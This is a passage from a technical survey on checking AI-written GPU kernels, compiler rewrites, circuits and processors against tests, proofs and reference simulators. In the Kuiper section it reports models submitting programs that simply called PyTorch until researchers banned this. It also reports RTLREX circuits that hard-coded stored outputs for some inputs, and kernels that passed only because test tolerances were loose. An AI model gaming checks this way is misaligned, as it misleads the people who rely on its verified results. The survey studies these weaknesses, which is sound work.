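Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, with five attempts per task, and ran each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed on one of the four sets, and 26 of these tasks were single operations. Some failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 on the tripled ones.

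The team also switched PyTorch to a faster mode, TF32, that rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications to fewer bits. With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's code fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Most of that drop came from the faster baseline, not the stricter tests.

Testing on four fixed sets of inputs still misses some kernels that rely on the test data. Two language models and then a person reviewed the 453 kernels that remained faster than PyTorch, and found four more. The tests also leave out unusual values. Zeros stay unchanged when the other inputs are negated, so no input becomes a negative zero. The team also dropped any set on which the reference itself returned an infinity or a NaN.

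The tolerance causes errors in both directions. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, give an example with softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

y_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n)).

The test uses rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes, because the tolerance is 0.0001. Conversely, a textbook loop for multiplying a matrix by a vector failed, with a maximum difference of 53.5. Each output is the sum of about a million products, so it averages roughly 262,000 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The error is then only about 0.02%, but that still exceeds the relative tolerance of 0.01%. A summation method that compensates for rounding errors reduced the difference to about 0.03.

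Other benchmarks have similar tests. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK test each kernel with a fixed input shape, number format and tolerance.

### From PyTorch and CUDA to Lean

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system, developed at Imperial College London and Logos Research, that replaces the tests with two proofs.

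1. A language model receives the PyTorch program and writes a CUDA kernel. It also writes annotations for VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs.
2. A fixed translator turns the PyTorch program into a specification in Lean, using definitions from a library called TorchLean.
3. A second fixed translator turns the kernel into a sequential program in Lean. The program's postcondition comes from the PyTorch specification, not from the kernel.
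4. An automatic solver, cvc5, tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If it fails, the model can work on the proof for up to 300 seconds.
5. VerCors checks that the kernel stays within its arrays and has no data races.
6. If either check fails, the model receives the feedback and starts a new attempt. It has five, not counting kernels that the second translator cannot process.

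The sequential translation is valid only if the kernel has no data races, so VerCors has to prove that there are none.

The team chose 30 KernelBench tasks that both translators could handle. Eleven were functions that treat each number separately, such as ReLU, and eight were matrix multiplications. Seven combined a matrix multiplication with further steps, and four, including softmax, combined all the numbers in a row or array.

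Browne and colleagues ran two models, which they introduce as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In their results, they call the second one "GPT-5-fast". The two names presumably refer to the same model, since they say in a footnote that they used the "fast" variants of both models, which differ only in throughput.

| Type of task | Tasks | Opus 5: equivalent | Opus 5: safe | Opus 5: both | GPT-5.6 Terra: equivalent | GPT-5.6 Terra: safe | GPT-5.6 Terra: both |
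|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number separately | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Multiplication and further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Whole row or array | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 11 |

A kernel counted under "both" only if it passed the two checks in the same attempt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the equivalence check on all eight matrix multiplication tasks and the safety check on six, but passed both in the same attempt on only four, so on at least two tasks it passed the checks in different attempts. Browne and colleagues write that the models passed the safety check on the same 23 tasks, but only the totals match, because the counts for each task type differ.

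A kernel without a proof may still be correct. Opus 5's first kernel for one matrix multiplication was safe, but VerCors could not confirm that its reads stayed within the arrays. Opus 5 then added the array sizes to the annotations without changing the code. The gap in equivalence between the models arose partly because GPT-5.6 Terra wrote some kernels that differed from the reference, but Browne and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the more complex tasks to proofs that the model could not finish in time. Each model was run only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

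### Negative zero and NaN

Because of the sign bit, IEEE formats have two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but 1/+0 is plus infinity and 1/−0 is minus infinity. In a task that ends with ReLU, Opus 5's first three attempts used a test equivalent to this one:

```c
out[i] = (y < 0.0f) ? 0.0f : y;
```

If `y` is −0, the comparison is false and the result is −0, but the reference returns +0, so the check failed. The model later tried the same line with `<=`, which agrees with the reference on every input, but the check still failed because the automation could not prove that the two match. The check passed when the model wrote a version that keeps positive numbers and NaNs and turns everything else into +0.

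The first version is correct over the real numbers, where there is only one zero and the line returns the larger of y and 0 for every y. An ordinary test would miss the difference even if it included −0, because the two zeros are equal when the outputs are compared.

The difference may not matter in this kernel, because `y` is the result of a sum. Under default rounding, adding two numbers gives −0 only if both are −0, so a running total that starts at +0 never becomes −0 when the hardware multiplies and adds in separate steps. If it does both in one step, a tiny negative product added to +0 may round to −0. Browne and colleagues do not discuss whether `y` can be −0 at this point.

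The second case concerns softmax. Stable implementations subtract the row's largest value m from every input before taking exponentials, because e^100 is too large for a 32-bit float. GPT-5.6 Terra found m with CUDA's `fmaxf`, which ignores a NaN if the other operand is a number, whereas the reference's maximum returns NaN in that case. For the row (1, NaN, 2), `fmaxf` gives m = 2 and the reference gives m = NaN. All five of Terra's attempts failed the equivalence check, while Opus 5 copied the reference's definition of the maximum and passed.

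The real numbers contain no NaN, so this difference also disappears in a proof over the reals. Here the floating-point outputs may agree too. With m = 2, the kernel still computes e^(NaN − 2), which is NaN under any normal exponential function. That makes the denominator NaN, and therefore every output, as in the reference. This argument doesn't work in the Lean proof, which assumes nothing about the exponential, not even that it returns NaN for NaN. The mismatch is more serious in a ReLU written as `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, which turns a NaN into 0 and can hide an earlier error.

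### The table maker's dilemma

These proofs treat the exponential as an unknown function because the IEEE standard recommends correct rounding for such functions but does not require it. A correctly rounded function always returns the exact result rounded to the target format. A few extra bits are always enough to decide which way to round a sum or product, but for exponentials and similar functions nobody knows in advance how many digits a given input will need, a problem called the table maker's dilemma.

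Suppose a table of exponentials has three digits per entry, and a calculation accurate to five decimal places gives 1.23500. The exact value could be just below 1.235, which rounds to 1.23, or just above, which rounds to 1.24. More digits may show which is right, or may just give 1.2350000. A finite format has finitely many inputs, so some precision is enough for all of them, but it can be hard to find and require a lot of computation to use. Many libraries therefore allow small errors, so two of them can return different bits for the same exponential.

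Browne and colleagues represent each such function by a symbol without a definition. For the sigmoid function, both models wrote essentially this kernel:

```c
if (i < n) out[i] = 1.0f / (1.0f + expf(-x[i]));
```

The specification contains the same formula with the same symbol. The solver can therefore prove the two formulas equal without computing an exponential, and the result holds whatever function the symbol represents. In another task, GPT-5.6 Terra once used `__expf`, a faster approximation. The translator gives that function its own symbol, so the proof failed, and the model went back to `expf`.

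The proof applies to real hardware only if the PyTorch reference and the kernel use the same exponential function. Browne and colleagues note that they do if both run on the same device and call the same library routine, but may not if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. The method also rejects some harmless rewrites. For example, it rejects replacing e^x/(1 + e^x) with 1/(1 + e^(−x)) because that relies on the rule e^a · e^b = e^(a+b), which rounding can break.

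### What the Lean and VerCors proofs take on trust

The equivalence proof is about a translation of the GPU kernel, and nobody has proved the translator correct. The translator is at least a fixed program, so others can inspect it and any bug in it would be repeatable. According to the paper's abstract, Lean's kernel, the small core program that validates proofs, always checks the floating-point proofs, but according to the description of the method, the system trusts the results of the solver cvc5. Proofs that the model completes itself must pass an audit for added assumptions.

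The model also writes the conditions under which VerCors checks the kernel's safety, such as the minimum size of an array. Its instructions call for the weakest reasonable conditions, but nothing enforces this. If a proof assumes that an array's length is a multiple of 256, it doesn't cover an array of 1,000 numbers. In the extreme case, no real call would satisfy the conditions. A later section covers the related problem of weak specifications.

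The Lean specification of a matrix multiplication includes the order in which the products are added, and the kernel must use the same order. But Martínez and Sorensen point out that PyTorch does not specify the order its own matrix multiplication uses. A kernel can therefore match the Lean reference bit for bit and still differ slightly from PyTorch. The fixed order also rules out many of the optimizations that make kernels fast. Browne and colleagues did not aim for speed, and the pipeline does not need a GPU.

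### Proofs over the real numbers

Proofs over the reals permit reordering, because real addition gives the same result in any order. ProofWright, an earlier system from NVIDIA and two universities, takes this approach. A fixed tool translates the PyTorch program into definitions in the proof assistant Rocq, mostly over integers or reals. A model then writes a formula for what the kernel computes, proves the formula equal to the definition, and rewrites it as a postcondition that VerCors checks against the CUDA code.

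Chatterjee and colleagues proved 74 of the 100 single-operation kernels safe. They proved full equivalence for 14, all of which compute each output with a separate thread. For three loss functions, they verified the first of two kernels but not the second, which adds up the results. Browne and colleagues covered matrix multiplications and softmax too, but they selected tasks that suited their translators, so the two success rates are not comparable.

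One of ProofWright's examples shows that a proof over the integers may not hold in floating-point arithmetic. The model described ReLU as (x + |x|)/2 and proved this equal to the usual definition over the integers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the formula fails for very large inputs. If x is 2 × 10^38, x + |x| exceeds the largest finite number, about 3.4 × 10^38, so the result is infinity instead of x.

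The last translation, from the formula to the postcondition, is another weak point. The published code for the same example omits the brackets and computes x + |x|/2, which is 3 for x = 2. The postcondition contains the same mistake, so VerCors would not detect it. This may be only a printing error, and Chatterjee and colleagues checked these translations by hand. They plan to replace the model with a fixed program for this step.

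Models have since become better at using VerCors. ProofWright's agent verified at most 13 of the 100 kernels without the guide it had built from earlier proofs, even when it had worked examples. Browne and colleagues gave their two models only brief advice, and each still proved safety on 23 of 30 tasks.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents VOLTA, a tool that compares two kernels directly. It works on PTX, the assembly-like code that NVIDIA's compiler produces from CUDA. VOLTA runs both kernels with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then decides whether the formulas are equal over the reals. It also reports any data race or deadlock it finds during the run. Driscoll and colleagues proved that without data races or deadlocks, every order of running the threads gives the same formulas, so VOLTA needs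 to run only one order.

For softmax on two numbers, the stable version's first output is

e^(x_1 − m) / (e^(x_1 − m) + e^(x_2 − m)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^m removes m and leaves the simple version. VOLTA accepts this pair, although the stable kernel uses the same `fmaxf` that caused the rejection in Lean. Because m cancels whatever its value, a kernel that didn't subtract the maximum would be equally correct over the reals. In 32-bit arithmetic, that kernel would compute infinity divided by infinity for the row (100, 0) and return NaN, whereas the stable kernel returns almost exactly 1.

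VOLTA's advantage is that it can check fast kernels. It took about 46 seconds to verify a model-written image convolution that had gone through 13 rounds of optimization and ran at 180% of PyTorch's speed. It also verified three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code, and found reads beyond the end of an array that caused no errors on the GPUs the team tried. However, it needs fixed array sizes and compares only one block of threads, assuming the others behave alike. It also ignores conversions between number formats, so it would not count rounding an intermediate result to 16 bits as a difference.

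Martínez and Sorensen had models write the kernels in Kuiper, a language that has built-in proofs and compiles to CUDA. With human guidance, Claude models produced verified versions of all 100 single-operation tasks. Of these, 14 have an exact floating-point specification according to the paper's text, or 22 according to its appendix. The other specifications require only that the result approximate a formula over the reals, with no limit on the error. The proofs also assume a few technical facts about memory. Early in the project, the models submitted programs that simply called PyTorch, until the researchers banned this.

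| Work | Arithmetic in the proof | Kernels covered | Differences that the proof ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne and colleagues | 32-bit floating point | 30 selected tasks | How the library computes exponentials |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Integers or reals | 14 of 100 tasks | Rounding, overflow, −0 and NaN |
| Driscoll and colleagues | Reals | Selected fast kernels of fixed size | Rounding, overflow, −0 and NaN |
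| Martínez and Sorensen | Exact for some tasks, approximate for most | All 100 tasks | The size of the error in approximate results |

Driscoll and colleagues note that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, so a specification that requires exact equality rejects most of them. A specification that requires equality over the reals accepts them, but it also accepts numerically useless kernels. A more suitable specification would limit how far each output may lie from the exact result and state how the kernel must treat infinities and NaNs.

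### Better specifications of floating-point arithmetic

Such a requirement needs theorems that connect the stored bits to real numbers. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) provides many of them in a Lean library. Each operation's specification fixes the exact output, including the sign of zero and the treatment of infinities and NaNs. For finite results in IEEE-style formats, further theorems state that the output is the exact real result rounded once, so the error is at most half the distance between neighbouring floating-point numbers. A proof about a whole kernel could add up these errors, but someone would still have to write it.

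FloatLib also specifies where rounding happens. A fused multiply-add computes a × x + b with one rounding, while a separate multiplication and addition round twice. In a 24-bit example format, with a = 1 + 2^−9, x = 1 − 2^−9 and b = −1, the exact product a × x is 1 − 2^−18. Separate multiplication rounds this to 1, and adding b gives 0. The fused operation returns −2^−18. This matters for proofs about CUDA source code because NVIDIA's compiler fuses such operations by default, so the machine code may round at different points than the source code indicates.

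George and colleagues also compared their binary arithmetic with TestFloat, an independent test program, on more than 102 million cases and found no differences. Their proofs show that the fast implementations match the specifications, and these tests give some evidence that the specifications match the standard.

*FLoPS* (2026) does similar work for P3109, a standard for the low-precision formats used in machine learning. It links each number's stored bits to an algebraic form that is easier to use in proofs and to a value that is either real or infinite. It also specifies what happens when a result is too large and how rounding works, including in formats with a single bit of precision. Huawei's HiFloat8 had no such independent specification in the *FormalRTL* experiment.

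Neither library makes every device compute the same exponential. Correct rounding would, because it allows only one result for each input. *ZIV* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that the next IEEE floating-point standard is expected to require it for core functions. The paper's programming language, named after Ziv's method, makes correctly rounded functions easier to write. Ziv's method first computes a quick approximation with a known error bound. If every value within the bound rounds to the same number, the method returns that number. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation with more precision, so only the difficult inputs take longer.

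The team rewrote 19 functions from two existing libraries in 2.6 times fewer lines, with competitive speed, and added three new functions. They proved that their compiler preserves a program's meaning, but that proof does not show that the program rounds correctly. The evidence that the new functions round correctly comes from tests on a billion random inputs. A 64-bit format has about 1.8 × 10^19 bit patterns, so the tests could easily have missed a rare input that needs more precision than the program uses.

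## Rewritten code and circuits checked against the original

Sometimes a model only has to make an existing program faster, reduce a circuit's power use, or make either easier to read. The original can serve as the reference, so nobody has to write a new specification. The model can usually read this reference, unlike in NotSoTiny, where it had to infer how a removed module behaved.

### Translation validation and refinement

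LLVM, an open-source compiler for languages such as C, C++ and Rust, translates programs into an intermediate language and optimizes them in that form before producing machine code. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, so proving all of it correct is impractical. Translation validation instead checks a single rewrite by comparing the code before and after.

In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a tool that checks a rewritten function against the original. It turns both versions into formulas for an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic and arrays. The solver searches for an input on which the new version does something that the old one did not allow. Running Alive2 on LLVM's test suite revealed 47 new bugs. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that a test may only look for an expected instruction in the output, so it can pass even if the optimized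 code is wrong. The same check works for rewrites by language models because it needs only the two versions of the function.

Alive2 checks refinement, a one-way relation, rather than equivalence. Lopes and Regehr give an example with 16-bit division, which looks like this in C:

```c
int16_t f(int16_t x, int16_t y) { return x / y; }
int16_t g(int16_t x, int16_t y) { return y == 0 ? 8888 : x / y; }
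```

Division by zero is undefined behaviour, so the language places no requirements on what happens. According to LLVM's manual, its developers could have defined the result as zero but had no interest in the result. A compiler may therefore replace `f` with `g`, which agrees with `f` whenever `y` is not zero. It cannot replace `g` with `f`, because `g` returns 8888 when `y` is zero and `f` leaves that case undefined. So `g` refines `f`, but the two are not equivalent.

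LLVM also has a milder form of undefined behaviour called poison. This is a meaningless value that spreads through later calculations and does no further harm unless the program uses it for something like choosing a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three cases:

- If the old version's behaviour is undefined, the new version may do anything.
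- If the old version returns poison, the new one may return any value, including poison, but must not do anything undefined.
- If the old version returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

Signed overflow is undefined in C, but the processor's vector instructions wrap around. A strict equivalence check could therefore reject a good rewrite only because it gives overflow a definite result.

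### Loops rewritten with vector instructions

Vector instructions process several numbers at once, such as eight 32-bit integers on processors with Intel's AVX2 instructions. Compilers often leave a loop unchanged because they cannot prove that its iterations are independent enough to run together. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite 149 test loops from TSVC, a compiler benchmark, with vector instructions.

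The team first compared each rewrite with the original on random arrays. One attempt per loop produced passing rewrites for 72 loops, and 100 attempts per loop raised that to 125. Alive2 then checked the rewrites for these 125 loops. If the result was inconclusive, the team simplified the problem, first by unrolling the original loop in the C code and then by checking one array element at a time.

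| Check | Loops | Proved | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2, original unrolled in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2, one element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Overall | 149 | 57 (38%) | 61 (41%) | 31 (21%) |

Alive2 refuted 37 rewrites that had passed the tests, or 39% of the 94 on which it reached a verdict. One of them was for the loop `s124`, which in essence computes

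```c
a[i] = (b[i] > 0 ? b[i] : c[i]) + d[i] * e[i];
```

The original reads `c[i]` only where `b[i]` is not positive. GPT-4's version always loads eight elements of `c` and then selects the ones it needs. If every element of `b` is positive, the original is safe even when `c` is too short, but GPT-4's version would read past the end of `c`. Random tests with full-length arrays do not expose this difference.

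The 57 proofs also assume that the arrays do not overlap, because Alive2 otherwise rejects even simple rewrites. For `a[i] = b[i] + 1`, Alive2 found a counterexample in which `b` starts one element before `a`, so each loop iteration depends on the result of the previous one.

The proofs also assume that the number of passes through the original loop is a multiple of the vector width. The loop `s453` multiplies successive elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's first version multiplied all of the first eight elements by 2, an error the tests caught. The second version used the right multipliers, and Alive2 proved it equivalent. But the published code stops when fewer than eight elements remain, so it never computes the last two elements of a ten-element array.

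Finally, the proofs cover only one pass of the vector loop. In `s453`, the multipliers have to rise by 16 after each group of eight elements. If GPT-4 had raised them by 8, the first group would still be right and the proof would succeed, but a test on a longer array would fail. Covering more passes is harder for the solver because it requires more copies of the original loop's body. Lopes and colleagues note that two passes may require 64 copies if each vector pass does the work of 32 ordinary ones.

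*VecTrans* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite loops in ordinary C so that the compiler could vectorize them itself. Alive2 compared the two versions before vectorization, when they still resembled each other. VecTrans vectorized 24 of 51 functions that the compilers had failed to vectorize. In a comparison of configurations, the share of functions vectorized fell from 46.2% to 32.7% without Alive2 and to 25.0% without the model-written tests. The tests helped more because Alive2 was often inconclusive on complex code.

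One wrong rewrite passed both checks. The core of the original function, `s481`, is this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < LEN_1D; i++) {
  if (d[i] < 0) return;
  a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
}
```

The rewrite first searches all of `d` for a negative number and returns without changing `a` if it finds one. If `d` begins with 1 and −1, the original updates `a[0]` and then stops, while the rewrite updates nothing. The tests missed this difference because they used mostly positive numbers.

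Zheng and colleagues attribute Alive2's mistake to bounded unrolling, but do not give the bound. Alive2 ignores any input that would take a loop past the bound. If the bound was a single pass, Alive2 checked only inputs with a negative `d[0]`, for which both versions do nothing. Two passes are enough to expose the fault, so a slightly higher bound would probably have caught it. Lopes and colleagues recommend a bound of at least two, even for optimizations that don't change loops.

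### Refinement proofs in Lean

Liao and colleagues avoid such bounds with a system called Trivet. Here the language model writes proofs about rewrites instead of the rewrites themselves.

1. A fixed program translates both versions into Lean and states the theorem that the new one refines the old. It splits the proof according to where undefined behaviour can arise, completes the routine cases and leaves gaps for the others.
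2. GPT-5.5 tries to fill the gaps. In parallel, it proposes up to five inputs on which the rewrite might fail.
3. Lean checks the proof or confirms the counterexample. If neither attempt succeeds within two hours, the case stays unresolved.

The team tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on LLVM's public repository. Trivet proved all 74 valid ones, refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones and left one unresolved. Half of the transformations do not fix the bit width of their operands. For these, a single Trivet proof covers every permitted width, while Alive2 has to check each width separately.

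On the 30 valid transformations with fixed widths and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and Trivet proved all 30. The team chose 15 of these cases because Alive2 could not finish them in ten seconds, so the results don't show how often Alive2 usually fails. One of these hard cases replaces the test (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true". For 32-bit unsigned integers, Alive2 ran out of time after two hours, while Trivet needed under six minutes. On the 15 easy cases, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it would make sense to try Alive2 first.

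For loops, Trivet uses induction. In one example, the original divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result x and counts the subtractions in q. It stops when x is less than b and returns q. The rewrite replaces all this with one division, n / (a · b). GPT-5.5 proposed an invariant whose main part is

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This holds at the start, when q is 0 and x is ⌊n / a⌋. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one, so the sum stays the same. When the loop ends, ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q is the required answer. The argument works for any number of subtractions.

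The unresolved case replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x · n. The two agree for ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the product is poison. None of GPT-5.5's five proposals established this.

Trivet handles only integer code that does not access memory, and it handles loops only if they have one simple form and the rewrite removes them entirely. It could not check the array loops that LLM-Vectorizer and VecTrans rewrote, so those loops still need bounded checks and tests.

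### Circuits rewritten to save power

A correct rewrite is not always an improvement. One of the VecTrans functions ran at 0.81 times its original speed. According to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), LLVM's developers accept an optimization only if it is correct and measurably beneficial. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2027) applies the same two requirements to circuits.

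A register uses power at every clock tick, even if its value stays the same. Clock gating switches off the clock to a register when it has nothing new to store. For example, the upper half of an 8-bit counter changes only when the lower half is full:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  cnt[3:0] <= cnt[3:0] + 1;
  if (cnt[3:0] == 4'b1111)
    cnt[7:4] <= cnt[7:4] + 1;
end
```

This circuit counts exactly like a plain 8-bit counter, but the synthesis tool can now gate the clock to the upper four bits in 15 of every 16 cycles.

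In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first wrote idle, typical and peak workloads for each design. Four agents based on the same model then each applied one gating technique. Every rewrite had to pass sequential equivalence checking against the original before the team measured its power. The rewrite also had to use less power than the last accepted version, meet the timing target and add no more than 10% to the area. If an agent failed ten times, its changes were discarded.

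Across five designs and three workloads, power fell by 23.6% on average. The savings ranged from 59% for an idle encryption circuit to 3% for a RISC-V processor under a typical load. A single agent without instructions on the techniques saved 8.6%, and a commercial tool saved 4.1%. The flow rejected some of the commercial tool's rewrites, including one for a decryption circuit, because the checker could not verify them. Some of those rewrites may have been correct, so the tool may be able to save more than 4.1%.

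If a model-written test uses an unrealistic workload, the estimate of the power saved can be misleading, but a wrong circuit still cannot pass because of it, since the equivalence check does not use the workload. The workloads for one design, a serial port, exercised only 52% of its lines of code.

### Readable circuits recovered from gates

Engineers sometimes have only a circuit's netlist, which lists its gates and the connections between them. *RTLREX* uses GPT-5.6 Sol to recover readable Verilog from a netlist, or from a truth table that lists the output for every input. The largest netlist in the experiments has 91,584 gates, and the recovered version is a sum of 13 products.

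RTLREX reports inconclusive checks, including timeouts, as unknown. An earlier tool, WolFEx, could return "true" if it found no counterexample before time ran out, so its reported successes may include unproven circuits.

RTLREX recovered readable versions of all 30 netlists in one set and proved that they matched the originals. Ordinary equivalence checking was enough for 15 of them, and the others needed algebra or a combination of methods. For the largest netlist, the system built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the original gates but rearranged the final addition. It then used an equivalence checker to match the original to the intermediate circuit, and algebra to match the intermediate circuit to the readable version.

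Exhaustive simulation confirmed every answer on a second set of 100 truth tables, but only 80 of the answers described the computation in terms of whole numbers or fields. The other 20 remained formulas over single bits. The same model without RTLREX's specialized tools produced 81 correct circuits. Of the other 19 attempts, 17 produced no circuit, one was wrong and one was inconclusive.

Three of the 81 correct circuits contained special cases for individual inputs. One computed a general formula but substituted stored outputs for six input values. All three passed the equivalence check because their outputs were correct for every input. The check does not measure readability, so the team reviewed the source code separately and did not count these three as readable.

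### Faults in the original

A rewrite also has to preserve the original's mistakes to pass the check. If a model corrected the faulty adder from the first section while simplifying it, the new circuit would fail.

A rewrite has to reproduce the original's behavior even where that behavior may be a mistake. In some branches of one RTLREX netlist, the sum of two inputs counts as 511 when it is 511, but as −512 when it is 512. The original apparently stores the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which cannot exceed 511. It is unclear from the netlist alone whether the designer intended this or overlooked it, but GPT-5.6 Sol had to reproduce it either way.

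Refinement is less strict where the original's behaviour is undefined, so a rewrite with a valid refinement proof can still break a working program. For example, a C program may rely on signed overflow wrapping around because the old machine code did that, and the rewrite may return something else. The proof also depends on an agreed meaning for LLVM's intermediate language. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible rules for how one common instruction treats poison, and different parts of LLVM followed different ones. This inconsistency had led to wrongly compiled programs, and the team had to help LLVM's developers agree on one rule before either the compiler or the checker could be correct.

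## Case reports of whole processors checked against an instruction-set reference

A team designing a new processor can check it against the definition of the instruction set, even though there is no original to compare it with. In RISC-V, for example, `add x5, x6, x7` puts the sum of registers x6 and x7 into x5, drops any carry and advances the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, by four bytes. The manual specifies what happens to the carry, which a request for "an 8-bit adder" would leave unspecified.

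Since 2025, several groups have used language models to design or improve whole processors, checking the results against an instruction-set reference. Nearly all of them did this by running programs on the processors, so their evidence is closer to a testbench score than to an equivalence proof.

### Comparing traces

Spike, an open-source simulator, runs compiled RISC-V programs and can log what each instruction changes. The RISC-V model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, is a machine-readable definition that can also run programs. According to Veryl's *Heliodor*, which describes an open multicore processor, the official RISC-V compatibility tests take their expected results from the Sail model. Heliodor passed all 506 tests, but the suite doesn't cover vector instructions, so the processor's developers had to check those separately.

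Most processors work on several instructions at once, while Spike executes them one at a time. Engineers therefore compare the two when an instruction retires, which is when its results become final.

1. Run a test program in Spike and log the result of every instruction.
2. Run the same program on the simulated core and record the same information at each retirement.
3. Compare the two logs entry by entry. The first mismatch shows where to start debugging.

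In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a bug in an early version of VerCore, a processor that an AI agent built at their company, Verkor. When the instruction at address 0x2008 jumped to 0x2020, the core should have discarded the instruction it had already fetched from 0x200c, but it executed it. At that point in the log, Spike, the reference simulator, had written 0x3224 to register x2, while VerCore had written 0x300c to x5. The agent traced the mismatch to the logic that clears the pipeline after a jump.

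A matching trace is stronger evidence of correctness when the log records more of what the processor does. VerCore's testbench compared the registers and the memory transactions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo compared the program counter and the value written to a register. This comparison would miss a wrong value stored in memory until a later instruction loaded it.

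Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, compared even less. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a simple core, and the check against Spike compared only instruction counts. Spike's count differed from the core's by exactly 4,991 in each of 40 standard tests, which Hsu attributes to Spike's communication with its host. Hsu concludes that both executed the same sequence of instructions, but a constant difference in counts does not prove that. A core that subtracted when it should add would keep the same count until some branch depended on the result. The tests make up for much of this because they check their own results and branch to a failure routine if one is wrong.

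### Proofs for each instruction

A matching trace covers one program with one set of data. The basic 32-bit instruction set, RV32I, has 40 instructions, so a five-stage pipeline can hold about 100 million different sequences of them, not counting different registers and values.

riscv-formal, a framework from YosysHQ, lets a solver choose the program instead. The designer adds outputs to the core that report each retired instruction, the values it read and the values it wrote. A separate property then covers each kind of instruction. For addition, its core looks roughly like this:

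```verilog
if (rvfi_valid && is_add && rvfi_rd_addr != 0) begin
  assert (rvfi_rd_wdata == rvfi_rs1_rdata + rvfi_rs2_rdata);
  assert (rvfi_pc_wdata == rvfi_pc_rdata + 4);
end
```

The condition on `rvfi_rd_addr` is needed because register x0 always holds zero. A model checker searches for any sequence of instructions and data that makes an assertion fail within a fixed number of cycles.

A check of this kind alone would miss VerCore's jump fault. The instruction at 0x200c should never have run, but it correctly added 0x1000 to its own address to get 0x300c. riscv-formal therefore also checks that each instruction retires at the address specified by the previous one, and that reading a register returns the value last written to it.

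Whoever translates the manual into these properties can make mistakes. Wu (2026), in *rvsail*, derives the properties from the Sail model instead, with 37 checks for the 32-bit base instruction set and 24 for the 64-bit one.

In the auto-arch-tournament project, an agent works in a loop, proposing changes to a five-stage RISC-V core. Ship or Skip's *Auto-Arch Tournament vs SkyPilot Research Agents* describes how each change goes through 53 symbolic formal checks before any speed measurement counts. According to AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip*, ten of 73 proposals survived and together raised the core's benchmark score by 92%. Some of the other 63 were correct, since the loop also discards correct changes that bring no gain.

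### Design Conductor and VerCore

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, received a 219-word requirements document, Spike, the instruction-set manuals and a compiler. The document specified a five-stage pipelined core that supports RV32I plus multiplication and starts at most one instruction per cycle, in program order. The core had to average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, with a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz.

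In 12 hours it produced several versions of the core, each with a complete layout. The best one reached 1.48 GHz in timing analysis and scored 3,261 (about 2.2 points per megahertz) on CoreMark, a small benchmark for embedded processors.

The agent first wrote a testbench for each module, then one for the whole core that runs a compiled program and compares the core's registers and memory transactions with Spike's. The requirements called for a "cycle-by-cycle" test, but Spike does not model a pipeline, so the comparison can check only what each instruction does, not when it does it. Krishna and colleagues report that the core matched Spike on many test programs, but they name only CoreMark and MD5 (a hash function) and describe no proof.

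Both are ordinary compiled programs. If the others were similar, the comparison may have barely tested instructions that compilers rarely use, such as `mulhsu`, which multiplies a signed number by an unsigned one. The module tests may have covered `mulhsu`, but the agent wrote those tests without Spike as an independent reference.

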